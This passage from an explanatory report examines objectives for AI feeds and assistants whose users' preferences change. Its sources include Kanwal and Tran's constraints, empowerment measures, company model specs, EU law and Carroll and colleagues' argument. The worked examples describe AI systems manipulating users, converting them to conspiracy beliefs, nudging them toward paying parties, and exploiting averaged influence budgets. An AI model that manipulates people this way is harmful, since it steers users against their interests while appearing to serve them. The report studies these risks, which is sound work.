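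Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score is fine when the aims are measurable, comparable, stable and can be traded off against each other, as in writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Otherwise, they want the system to work out which requirements apply before it optimises anything, and to treat asking a question, refusing and passing the matter to a human as possible actions. They also admit that words like "non-manipulative" have no fixed boundary across settings. Limits that use such words therefore depend on how well the words are defined.

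### Five constraints

Kanwal and Tran have tried to supply definitions. Their AI maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing over the whole course of events, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers. If someone works long hours to support their family and the hours begin to harm the family, the AI should help bring the goal back into line with the commitment behind it. The constraint measures the disagreement between layers at each step and caps the total.
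- **Reflective endorsement** requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence** caps how far the AI may move the person from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the AI to increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences. It applies to facts only, and not to moral disagreements.
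- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the AI to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want, or when what they want is unstable.

In this report's notation, the constraint on reflective endorsement is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\xi;\, \theta_H) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\xi$ is the course of events, $\theta_H$ the person's last state of mind, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ their dissatisfaction from that standpoint. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The designer chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

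Bounded influence compares the person's average state of mind at each step under the AI's policy $\pi$ with the average under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H} \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is the total budget for influence and $\delta$ is the most allowed at any one step. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta$ as a limit on speed, but the constraint as written limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly they got there.

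### Bob under two of the constraints

To apply these formulas to Bob, let natural Bob be 0 and influenced Bob 1, and let $d$ be the difference between the two numbers. The baseline is inaction, which leaves him at 0. Each dose of conspiracy content puts him at 1 for one step, so the total influence equals the number of doses. Dissatisfaction is the highest total that Bob's last self would give to any ten-step course, minus the total it gives to the actual one. Suppose the designer sets $B = 3$, $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 100$.

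| Course over ten steps | Total influence | Dissatisfaction at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never influence | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| Influence at the last three steps | 3 | 1,400 | Blocked by endorsement |
| Influence nine times, then stop | 9 | 990 | Blocked by both |
| Always influence | 10 | 0 | Blocked by the budget |

Neither constraint is enough alone. Reflective endorsement allows the AI to convert Bob completely, because influenced Bob is delighted with ten steps of conspiracy content. It blocks partial influence, which leaves his final self wishing for either more or less of it. The budget allows the AI to influence him at the last three steps. If real-time reward is the estimate of wellbeing, the AI would do so, because that earns 170 and inaction earns 100. Together, the constraints permit only inaction, which is the result most designers want.

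That success depends on treating Bob as one person whose future is certain. The budget applies to averages, so an AI that serves many users like Bob can influence some far more than others. Suppose it picks 30% of them at random, influences those users at every step and leaves the others alone. The average state of mind is then 0.3 at each step after the first, and the total influence over ten steps is exactly 3, within the budget. Reflective endorsement doesn't rule this policy out, because the converted users and the untouched ones all end with a dissatisfaction of 0. The policy earns an average of 310 per user, so the AI would prefer it to inaction. Even a much stricter $\delta$ of 0.3 would not prevent it. The designer can close this loophole by applying the budget to every user's actual course of events, but the AI could then break the rule by chance whenever people respond unpredictably.

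Epistemic integrity protects Bob better if the conspiracy theory is false and the designer knows it. The AI then must not make him believe it, whatever his later self would say. But a feed can give someone a lopsided view of the world even when every story it shows is true, and it is unclear how to score that as an error in any particular belief. The constraint could also interfere with ordinary teaching, since chemistry teachers often begin with a simple picture of the atom that they later correct.

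### How the original question comes back

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the baseline, the distance measure and the thresholds open, and call each partly a moral choice. Much depends on these choices, as Bob's case shows.

With a budget of $B = 2$, the AI can score at most 80 for a single Bob by influencing him, so it leaves him alone. With $B = 3$ and no other constraint, it influences him. A designer can choose the lower budget only because they already know they want to protect Bob. For a personal trainer whose client has the same scores, the designer would want a budget of 10.

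The distance measure has the same problem. If an interest in running and a belief in a conspiracy theory are both numbers on scales from 0 to 1, then someone who takes up running has moved as far as Bob, and any limit that stops the feed from converting Bob also stops it from turning that person into a runner. The designer could count a change in political outlook as ten times larger than a change in hobbies, but that is a judgement about which changes matter, and an open-ended feed would need one for every subject it covers.

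With a bad baseline, a budget on influence can force the AI to steer people, just as an exact ban can. If the baseline is a typical competitor that would leave Bob alone for five steps and then convert him, a feed that never shows him conspiracy content differs from it by 5. To get within a budget of 3, the feed would have to convert him for at least two of the remaining steps. Kanwal and Tran suggest different baselines for different settings, such as a human tutor for education. They recognise that inaction is a poor baseline for people whose present course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

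Requiring inner coherence doesn't settle which layer should change. Alice's appetite conflicts with her wish to be healthy, and an assistant can end the conflict by improving her diet or by persuading her to stop caring about her health. Kanwal and Tran mostly have the lower layers adjust to the higher ones, which would protect Alice's wish to be healthy. But a conspiracy theorist who has started to have doubts is also in inner conflict, and his higher layers may be the ones that need to change.

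A cap on influence is still useful because it limits the damage from a mistaken objective, whichever self is right, and a designer can set one without a complete theory of whose judgement counts. Kanwal and Tran also propose that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a weather app could do without the ones a companion chatbot needs. Designers could at least use this to decide which systems need care first.

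### Keeping options open

An assistant that doesn't know what someone values, or will come to value, could aim to leave them as many choices as possible. The economist Robert Sugden developed a version of this idea in a 2004 article and in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Sugden wanted a standard for economic policy that doesn't assume people have coherent preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, having more options is good for people, so a set of options is at least as good as any smaller set it contains. He argues that people can accept this standard if they regard all their past and future choices as their own, including those they now dislike. Such a person wants to be free to act on whatever they turn out to want.

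Applying the criterion to an AI avoids choosing between a person's selves, because it doesn't depend on what any of them prefers. It counts against the robot in Overcooked that stops a player from delivering an onion. But it also counts against giving Alice the fewer options she asked for, and Sugden doubts that many people really want others to restrain them. The criterion gives almost no guidance for a feed. If a chess video replaces a marathon video, neither the old set of videos nor the new one contains the other, so the criterion can't rank them. If users can find both videos by searching, their opportunities haven't changed, even though the feed has changed what they notice.

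Researchers in AI have a numerical relative of Sugden's idea, called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much control someone has over what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p}\ I(A_{1:n};\, S_n \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A_{1:n}$ the person's next $n$ actions and $S_n$ the situation that results. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the actions would reveal about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways $p$ of choosing the actions. If a user can reliably reach any of eight pages by tapping, her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the app ignores her taps and shows one of a thousand pages at random, her empowerment is zero despite the variety, because she doesn't control which page appears.

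An assistant can try to raise this number for its user without knowing her goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train a coding assistant. The assistant learned to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the next step was uncertain, so that the programmer could decide. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They also accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them. In simulations, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a model trained on examples in the usual way. These are good results for a small study, but a programmer usually arrives with a goal and keeps it for the session, so the results are little evidence about an assistant whose user's goals change over years.

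*When Empowerment Disempowers*, also from 2025, found that in simple grid worlds with more than one person, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment often reduced another's control and rewards, even though people's goals were fixed. Maximising everyone's empowerment jointly reduced this harm, but the user did somewhat worse. On a social network, one user's power to reach an audience partly reduces other people's control over what they see.

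Empowerment can also miss changes in what people want, because it measures what they could do rather than what they would do. Bob, as the example describes him, takes no actions, so his empowerment is zero whether or not the AI influences him. If he had a switch that turned conspiracy videos on and off, he would have one bit of empowerment. He would keep that bit after his conversion as long as the switch worked, although influenced Bob would never turn the videos off. Kanwal and Tran see part of this problem and want the measure to include people's future beliefs and preferences as well as the outside world. A designer would then need to know which changes of mind a person can bring about or reverse, which is close to what Ammann asks about Finley.

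Another weakness is that commitments lower the score. Training for a marathon and raising a child both use up evenings that could have gone to other things. An assistant that maximised empowerment would discourage both, unless it looked far enough ahead to see the options they open up. It could also encourage dependence. Suppose a user can bring about 4 outcomes alone and 64 with the assistant's help. If years of relying on it leave her able to bring about only 2 alone but still 64 with help, her empowerment with the assistant present is still 6 bits. Measuring it with the assistant switched off would show the loss, but would not count the assistant's help.

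### What companies tell their chatbots

Chatbot developers already use rules about influence. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also says that it wants users to have as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. The document ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, but users can change many of the defaults, and OpenAI places as many instructions as it can at the lowest level to avoid paternalism.

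Several rules concern influence directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) asks models to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer them with an agenda, while still giving critical feedback where it is useful. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a root rule added in October 2025 discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI added principles for teenagers that December and clarified in August 2026 how chatbots should relate to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that responses should be for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

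For most requests, these rules have the assistant follow what the user wants now. In the October 2025 version, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank if the two conflict. Taken literally, this rule lets Alice's request for fast food cancel her standing order to refuse it, although the assistant is also supposed to consider the intent behind instructions. Where the root rules apply, OpenAI's judgement overrides the user's, so someone who wants a chatbot to become their only companion can't switch off the protection against this. The company also decides what counts as emotional reliance or as time that does no good. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

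Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. It wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

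Anthropic also wants Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. By default, Claude keeps its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Anthropic's reason is that a model that talks to so many people could shift a society's views in a way that no individual could. Businesses that build on Claude may change many of its defaults, but may not have it manipulate users against their own interests.

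Anthropic's approach usually relies on what the user would endorse on reflection, so it resembles an objective based on informed preferences, with honesty as a firm limit. But Claude has to estimate what the user would endorse, often from a single conversation. Where a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. This leaves a lot to Claude's judgement, and a user who disagrees with its estimate has no one else to appeal to within the conversation.

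### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

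Under the law, a company can't excuse manipulation just by pointing out that influenced Bob is happy afterwards. The test is based on what the person would have decided without the technique, which is close to the comparison with inaction. Regulators and courts must then judge the harm, and must also decide what counts as an "appreciable" impairment or a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, state that a company need not have intended the harm. Even so, a feed that simply ranks posts by predicted clicks may not be using a banned technique. The conditions also concern decisions, so they fit a vulnerable user whom a chatbot talks into a dangerous purchase better than someone whose tastes have drifted over three years.

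The Digital Services Act covers feeds more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use to choose content, and how users can change them. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them easily at any time. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Kanwal and Tran's model also treats the choice of content and the way the interface presents it as separate sources of influence.

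These articles make the user's present choice decisive. That protects people who know what they want from a feed, without paternalism, but it does less for people the feed has already changed. Influenced Bob will leave the profiling on, and, as with X's algorithm, switching it off may not undo its effects. The law also doesn't specify what the alternative without profiling should optimise. A list of the most popular posts would qualify, even if they were popular because they made people angry.

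Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess each year the systemic risks their services create, including foreseeable harm to civic discourse, minors, public health and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them, which may include changing the algorithm. The company makes the first judgement, independent auditors check it, and the European Commission can investigate and impose fines. These duties clearly cover a feed that draws large numbers of teenagers into self-harm content. They probably don't cover one that turns some users into runners and others into chess players, so the company can still decide which of those interests to encourage.

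## Can one formula tell manipulation from help?

Laws and company rules deal with blatant manipulation. That leaves thousands of small influences that nobody has reviewed, which would be much easier to handle if a formula could sort them. The system would learn how people score content before and after the system has changed them, then apply the formula to those scores to decide which changes to bring about. Carroll and colleagues argue that sorting influences this way may be impossible, because a harmful influence and a helpful one can produce identical scores.

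### Diana and the personal trainer

Their example is Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer. At each step, the trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

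| | Bob | Diana | Score for doing nothing | Score for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state of mind | Natural | Tired | 10 | −100 |
| Second state of mind | Conspiracy theorist | Energised | −100 | 100 |

In both cases, one step of influence always puts the person in the second state of mind, and one step of doing nothing always returns them to the first. Without the names, nobody could tell from the model which case it described. Yet many people would leave Bob alone but would at least be tempted to nudge Diana.

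### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bob's case and Diana's have the same structure, meaning the same pattern of states of mind, actions, probabilities and scores.
2. An objective that uses only this structure recommends the same thing in both cases.
3. The AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.
4. Therefore, any such objective recommends the wrong thing in at least one of the cases.

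The second premise follows from what it means to use only the structure. Let $f$ translate Bob's case into Diana's, so that natural Bob becomes tired Diana, showing conspiracy content becomes nudging, and so on. It turns each course of events $\xi$ into a matching course $f(\xi)$, and each policy $\pi$ into a matching policy $f(\pi)$. An objective uses only the structure if $U(f(\xi)) = U(\xi)$ for every course of events. Since the probabilities match as well,

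$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[U(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim f(\pi)}\left[U(\xi)\right],$$

so a policy is best for Bob exactly when its translation is best for Diana. Real-time reward, for instance, must give Diana the same totals as Bob. Adjusting the horizon doesn't separate the cases either, because any horizon long enough to get Diana moving also converts Bob.

An objective might rate both policies equally. The designer could then leave Bob alone and nudge Diana without violating it, but the designer, not the objective, would be telling the cases apart.

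The second premise holds for all eight objectives except privileged reward, because the designer of a privileged reward can name natural Bob as the judge in one case and energised Diana in the other. But the designer must already have decided both cases to choose those judges.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a system that starts at random in one of the two cases, and say that any choice of $U$ will make it behave wrongly in one of them. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because a course of events can include whether the person is Bob or Diana. A designer could therefore write a $U$ that uses natural Bob's scores for him and energised Diana's for her. They accept that designers can easily pick such ad hoc objectives for simple examples, but an open-ended feed offers too many kinds of influence for designers to do the same.

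### How easily two cases can match

Cases match very easily if different selves' scores have no common scale, though this match may look contrived because the same people chose both sets of numbers. Without a common scale, each self's scores have no fixed unit or zero point, so multiplying them all by a positive number or adding the same amount to each changes nothing that matters.

Suppose the user who became a runner used to score her ordinary feed at 6 and marathon videos at 5. Multiplying these scores by 110 and subtracting 650 gives 10 and −100, which are natural Bob's scores. If she now scores the feed at 2 and the videos at 9, a similar adjustment gives −100 and 100. If her tastes also change back and forth as Bob's do, her case has the same structure as his, even though she was almost indifferent to the videos and he dreaded the conspiracy theories. The same holds for any case with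 two actions, two selves who disagree about them and Bob's pattern of change.

With a common scale, the formula could distinguish a weak objection from a strong one. That would help protect people who dread a change, but it would not show whether to trust their later approval.

### Should the trainer nudge Diana?

The third premise is the easiest to reject, and Carroll and colleagues adopt it only for the sake of argument. They suggest that the energised Diana may better represent her "higher self", but also that nudging her may be paternalistic, because she may be right not to want the trainer to bother her. When they label the behaviour that different objectives produce, they mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess.

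By those labels, an AI that leaves both people alone does nothing wrong. So for anyone who thinks Diana's present wishes should decide the matter, this example is no reason to reject a cautious objective.

A stronger example would be a six-year-old who hates reading lessons but will love books once she can read. Suppose her scores are the same as Diana's. She will not forget how to read when the lessons stop, so she should be compared with a version of Bob who stays converted. Nearly everyone would choose to teach the child but not to convert Bob. Her age is a good reason to treat her differently, but the scores don't include it. Someone could still insist on leaving the child alone for consistency's sake, but keeping the formula is a weak reason not to teach her to read.

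### Describing the cases more fully

The model leaves out facts that could matter, such as that exercise is usually healthy and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on this incomplete description, but they argue that designers could hardly collect everything relevant from people, especially as scores. They find it quite plausible that a system would learn the same or very similar scores for cases about which people have opposite intuitions.

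The model also omits how the influence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics someone might use to get their way with another person, such as charming them, exaggerating the advantages or making them feel guilty. In Bob's and Diana's cases, a single action stands for whatever tactic the AI uses. A trainer could get Diana off the couch by reminding her how good she felt after her last workout or by inventing a warning from her doctor, and the model would represent both as the same action.

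Designers could list the lie as a separate action, since the model allows any number of actions. But if energised Diana is grateful for the result, she may score the lie at 100 too. Even a complete list of tactics might not be enough because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a tactic seems manipulative can depend on further details, such as whether the person was about to do something seriously immoral.

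It is more promising to represent what a person believes separately from what they prefer, as Kanwal and Tran do. In a model like theirs, Bob's conversion gives him false beliefs but Diana's workout does not, so the two cases no longer have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that could use this difference by scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

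Suppose that, with correct beliefs, even influenced Bob would score conspiracy content at −100 and its absence at 10. Diana's scores stay the same, because neither of her selves is mistaken about anything relevant. Adding up each self's corrected scores for the steps it lives through gives these totals over ten steps:

| | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Diana | 100 | 800 |

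So one formula can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, if it has the right information. Somebody would have to tell the system which beliefs are correct, and the system would have to estimate how Bob would feel without his false beliefs. The formula would still have the other faults of real-time reward, such as favouring changes that make people easier to please. It also would not help when a change of outlook doesn't depend on a factual mistake, as with many changes of political allegiance.

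### Putting the state of mind into the situation

Even if a single reward function takes the person's state of mind into account, the designer must still decide how to weigh what the person wants before a change against what they want after it. For example, Diana is tired before the trainer gets her off the couch and energised afterwards, so the designer must decide whether to score that step as −100, 100 or something else.

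Using the score given by the self at the start of each step produces real-time reward, while using the score given by the self at the end makes influence worthwhile even over a single step, in Bob's case as well as Diana's. Carroll and colleagues see no reason why this formulation should favour either choice.

In another version of the idea, Bob and Diana each have a true reward function that covers all their states of mind. The learned scores only approximate it, so the true functions might differ even though the scores match. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. Even if it does, they think learning it is infeasible, because that would require either correcting every bias in people's answers or questioning people in an ideal state of mind.

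### Letting people score the change itself

The basic model does not let people score changes in themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest that allowing this could better capture autonomy and the legitimacy of influence. Tired Diana might hate the nudge but like the idea of becoming someone who exercises, whereas Natural Bob would hate both the videos and the thought of believing them. A system that influenced people only if their first self welcomed the change could then nudge Diana but not show Bob the videos.

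The post *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* proposes something similar for training. An evaluator would judge how a model of someone's preferences had changed, and could reject the change if, for example, extremist material had radicalised the model. The evaluator wouldn't have to look at the content that caused the change. The post warns that this would make training much slower, and that complex topics may require ways of inspecting preferences that don't yet exist.

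This is an improvement, but the disagreement reappears in the new scores. Influenced Bob is likely to be glad he changed, so the designer still has to decide whose view of the change counts. The answers may also depend on the wording. Natural Bob might welcome becoming "someone who questions official accounts" and recoil from becoming "a conspiracy theorist", though both phrases could describe the same future.

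The reasons for a change can matter as much as anyone's opinion of it. *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* argues that when people's moral judgements shift while an AI is learning from them, designers need to understand why before deciding how to respond. If someone has thought harder about the same information, the system can give their later answers more weight. If the answers vary at random, it needs a method that tolerates noise. A record of only the earlier and later answers may not show which happened.

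### Turning any objective into an ordinary one

Theorem 2 of Carroll and colleagues shows that any chosen objective can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP, but the rewriting doesn't change which policies are best. The proof stores the whole history in the state and gives a reward of $U(\xi)$ at the last step, so the total reward for every course of events is still exactly $U(\xi)$.

Bob's case and Diana's each have four possible histories over two steps. Each of the last three columns gives the final payments under a different objective.

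| Actions | First self judges | Second self judges | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | 20 | −200 | 20 |
| Nothing, influence | −90 | 0 | −90 |
| Influence, nothing | −90 | 0 | −200 |
| Influence, influence | −200 | 200 | 0 |

Any of these columns produces an ordinary MDP. The best plan is to do nothing twice if the first self judges, and to influence twice if the second self does. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either column, because the designer has to choose one before the construction begins.

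It also doesn't make the resulting problem easy to solve. Ten steps with two possible actions at each step allow 1,024 sequences, and a choice of 1,000 posts at each step allows $10^{30}$. Some objectives don't require the full history. For real-time reward, for example, it is enough to add the person's present state of mind to the state of the world.

The theorem does help show the limits of the argument about Bob and Diana. If designers knew exactly what the AI should do in every situation, they could write a $U$ that gave 1 to any course of events in which the AI did it and 0 to all others. They could then use the theorem to convert $U$ into an ordinary reward function. The obstacle is therefore knowing the right behaviour, since designers who knew it could always write down a suitable objective.

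Carroll and colleagues show that if two cases have the same structure but call for different treatment, an objective that uses only the structure will get at least one of them wrong. They argue plausibly, but don't prove, that feeds face many such pairs. They also don't rule out an objective that succeeds with richer information, and the version of real-time reward with corrected beliefs succeeds on their own pair. Their more cautious wording, that the correct behaviour "may not be identifiable" from the structure alone, is therefore more reliable. It also fits the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences don't adequately represent what people value.

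### The eight objectives side by side

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each of their eight objectives in each of their examples and labelled how desirable each result was. They stress that the labels are their own judgements and that readers may disagree. If an objective has several best policies, they show the one that seems least desirable. In the table below, "good" means desirable, "bad" means undesirable, "unclear" means hard to assess, and "acceptable" means they gave qualified approval.

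| Objective | Bob | Derek, the poet | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence: bad | Leave alone: good | News, then clickbait at the last step: good | Nudge: unclear |
| Final reward | Influence: bad | Influence until the last step: bad | News: good | Nudge: unclear |
| Initial reward | Leave alone if he starts natural: good. Influence if he starts influenced: bad | Influence: bad | Clickbait: bad | Leave alone if she starts tired: acceptable. Nudge if she starts energised: unclear |
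| Natural-shifts reward | Leave alone: good | Influence: bad | Clickbait: bad | Leave alone: acceptable |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone: good | Leave alone: good | News: good | Leave alone: acceptable |
| Myopic reward | Leave alone while natural: good. Influence while influenced: bad | Influence: bad | Clickbait while users trust the feed: bad. News once they don't: good | Leave alone while tired: acceptable. Nudge while energised: unclear |
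| Privileged reward | Natural Bob judges, leave alone: good. Influenced Bob judges, influence: bad | Ambitious Derek judges, influence: bad. Unhappy Derek judges, leave alone: good | Trusting user judges, clickbait: bad. Disillusioned user judges, news: good | Tired Diana judges, leave alone: acceptable. Energised Diana judges, nudge: unclear |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone: good | Leave alone: good | News: good | Leave alone: acceptable |

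In every row, the AI treats Diana as it treats Bob, and only the labels differ. The argument implies this for objectives that use only the structure. Privileged reward also treats them alike if the designer picks corresponding selves for the two.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives with no bad labels. But they choose the default action in all four examples, so a system that always took the default action would get the same labels. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings too. It would sometimes act, though. For example, it would help Taylor choose a career. It would also make the man who drinks too little water anxious enough to reach his original target, a result that Carroll and colleagues label unclear.

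The good results in the clickbait example also depend on treating news as the default. If clickbait were the default, the user's trusting self would veto a switch to news, because under the earlier illustrative scores it gives clickbait 3 and news 2 per step, or 30 and 20 over ten steps. ParetoUD would then serve clickbait at every step, even though the disillusioned self prefers news.

The comparison also depends heavily on the labels for Diana. Anyone who thinks the trainer clearly ought to nudge her would mark both cautious objectives as bad in the last column. No objective would then do well in all four examples, unless a designer chose a different privileged self for each.

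### One feed and three directions

Suppose a feed's algorithm has learned how to change one user in any of three ways. A few weeks of carefully chosen posts could make her a keen climber, a supporter of a political party she now dislikes, or someone who spends little and saves the rest of her income. She currently prefers her usual feed to any of these changes, but whichever one she underwent, she would be glad of it afterwards.

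To keep the arithmetic simple, we give her Bob's scores and assume each change takes one step. At first, she scores the usual feed at 10 and each kind of new content at −100. After a change, she scores the usual feed at −100. She scores the content that changed her at 100 if she has become a climber, 110 if she has become a party supporter and 90 if she has become thrifty. The table gives the totals for ten steps of each kind of content.

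| | Usual feed | Climbing | Party | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 100 | 800 | 890 | 710 |
| Final reward | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |

Both objectives pick the party, only because its supporters are slightly more enthusiastic. Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD keep the usual feed, and would keep it even if she were deep in debt and thrift would change her life. None of the five objectives accounts for whether a change concerns a sport, an election or her bank balance.

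If the three new selves were equally enthusiastic, real-time and final reward would score all three changes equally, and the company could choose whichever change suited it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* warns that systems which learn individual preferences might gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve the user. A company that sells advertising for shops has a reason not to encourage thrift, and a political party might pay for new supporters.

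Most people would want to know more before deciding which changes the feed may encourage. Much of that information isn't in the scores and would have to come from different people.

| Information | How it could separate the cases | Who would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Her stated aims | She may have asked for help with saving but never mentioned climbing or politics | The user |
| Her circumstances | Debts make thrift more valuable, and a bad shoulder makes climbing riskier | The user, or a company that holds sensitive data about her |
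| The accuracy of the content | Party videos may misreport what opponents said, and savings videos may promote a fraud | Fact-checkers and subject experts |
| The method of persuasion | Some posts give reasons, while others work by fear or by hiding the other side | The company, with outside auditors to check |
| Who gains | A party may have paid for the posts, or the company may earn less if she stops shopping | The company and its advertisers |
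| Effects on other people | Her vote affects everyone, while her climbing mostly affects her | The people affected, through public debate and law |

A list of approved topics could not replace this information. Honest interviews with a party's candidates may be a better influence than savings videos that lead viewers to a fraud, even if most people are warier of political content in general. The designers would need answers about particular series of posts, and the feed produces new series all the time.

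The sources of these answers also differ in what they know and how reliable they are. The user knows her own aims best, but the feed may already have changed them by the time anyone asks. The company knows most about how its posts persuade and who paid for them, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Auditors have less at stake, but they can check only what the company lets them see.

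Even with all the answers, somebody has to decide how much each should count. If a party paid for posts that are entirely accurate, one person may find the payment disqualifying and another may think disclosing it is enough. A designer can write either view into an objective, but can't learn from the user's scores which is right.

The feed also affects people other than its user, and even a perfect record of her scores covers only what matters to her. For example, people who have never used the feed will live under the government she helps to elect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be adapted so that the changing scores represent the combined preferences of a whole society, but a large enough feed could change those preferences too.

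## How much AI systems change people, and compared with what

How much the choice of objective matters depends partly on facts researchers can measure. If feeds and chatbots hardly change anyone, an objective that rewards influence will do little harm. If they change people a lot, it matters whether users notice, because someone who notices can object or leave. It also matters whether users accept the influence, because manipulation is by definition something they would object to. Any estimate of how much people change also needs a baseline of what they would have thought without the AI.

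### What "doing nothing" means for a feed

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the AI can always do nothing. A social media feed has no equivalent option, because it has to put some post at the top, and even a blank page would change how users spent their evening. Researchers therefore compare the feed with a substitute for inaction, and what they measure depends on which substitute they choose.

| Stand-in | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
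|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | The effect of ranking, for people who follow a given set of accounts | The algorithm may have led them to those accounts |
| Random order | The effect of choosing posts for people instead of drawing them by lot | Somebody has to decide which posts go into the draw |
| Leaving the platform | The effect of everything on it, including friends and advertisements | People fill the time with something else |
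| The platform's usual feed | The effect of replacing it with a different one | It may already have changed its users |

Chronological feeds favour accounts that post often, so they aren't neutral even though nobody picks the posts. On X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones, so switching the algorithm off also meant getting more news. A chronological feed can also preserve the algorithm's earlier effects, because it includes accounts the algorithm led people to follow. Using such a feed as the baseline would hide part of what the algorithm had done. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

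Random order has the same fault if the posts come only from accounts the user follows. Drawing posts from the whole platform would avoid this, but many would be in languages the user can't read. A random feed also has its own effects on users, as it did in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulation.

Experiments in which people leave a platform measure the widest range of its effects. Gauthier and colleagues mention two in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. The first, in 2018, reduced political polarisation. The second, during the 2020 American election, seemed to lower support for Donald Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Such experiments can't separate the effect of ranking from that of friends' posts or advertisements. Their results also depend on what people do instead, since other activities, such as watching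 cable news, influence them too.

The lack of a clear baseline is the biggest problem for the objectives that looked safest. Real-time, final, initial and myopic reward don't need one. Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD and budgets for influence all compare the AI with inaction, so a company that adopted any of them would have to choose a stand-in for inaction, and could choose one that made its feed look harmless. For example, a platform whose users had spent years with its algorithm could use their present chronological feeds as the baseline and report almost no influence.

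### How much people change without an AI

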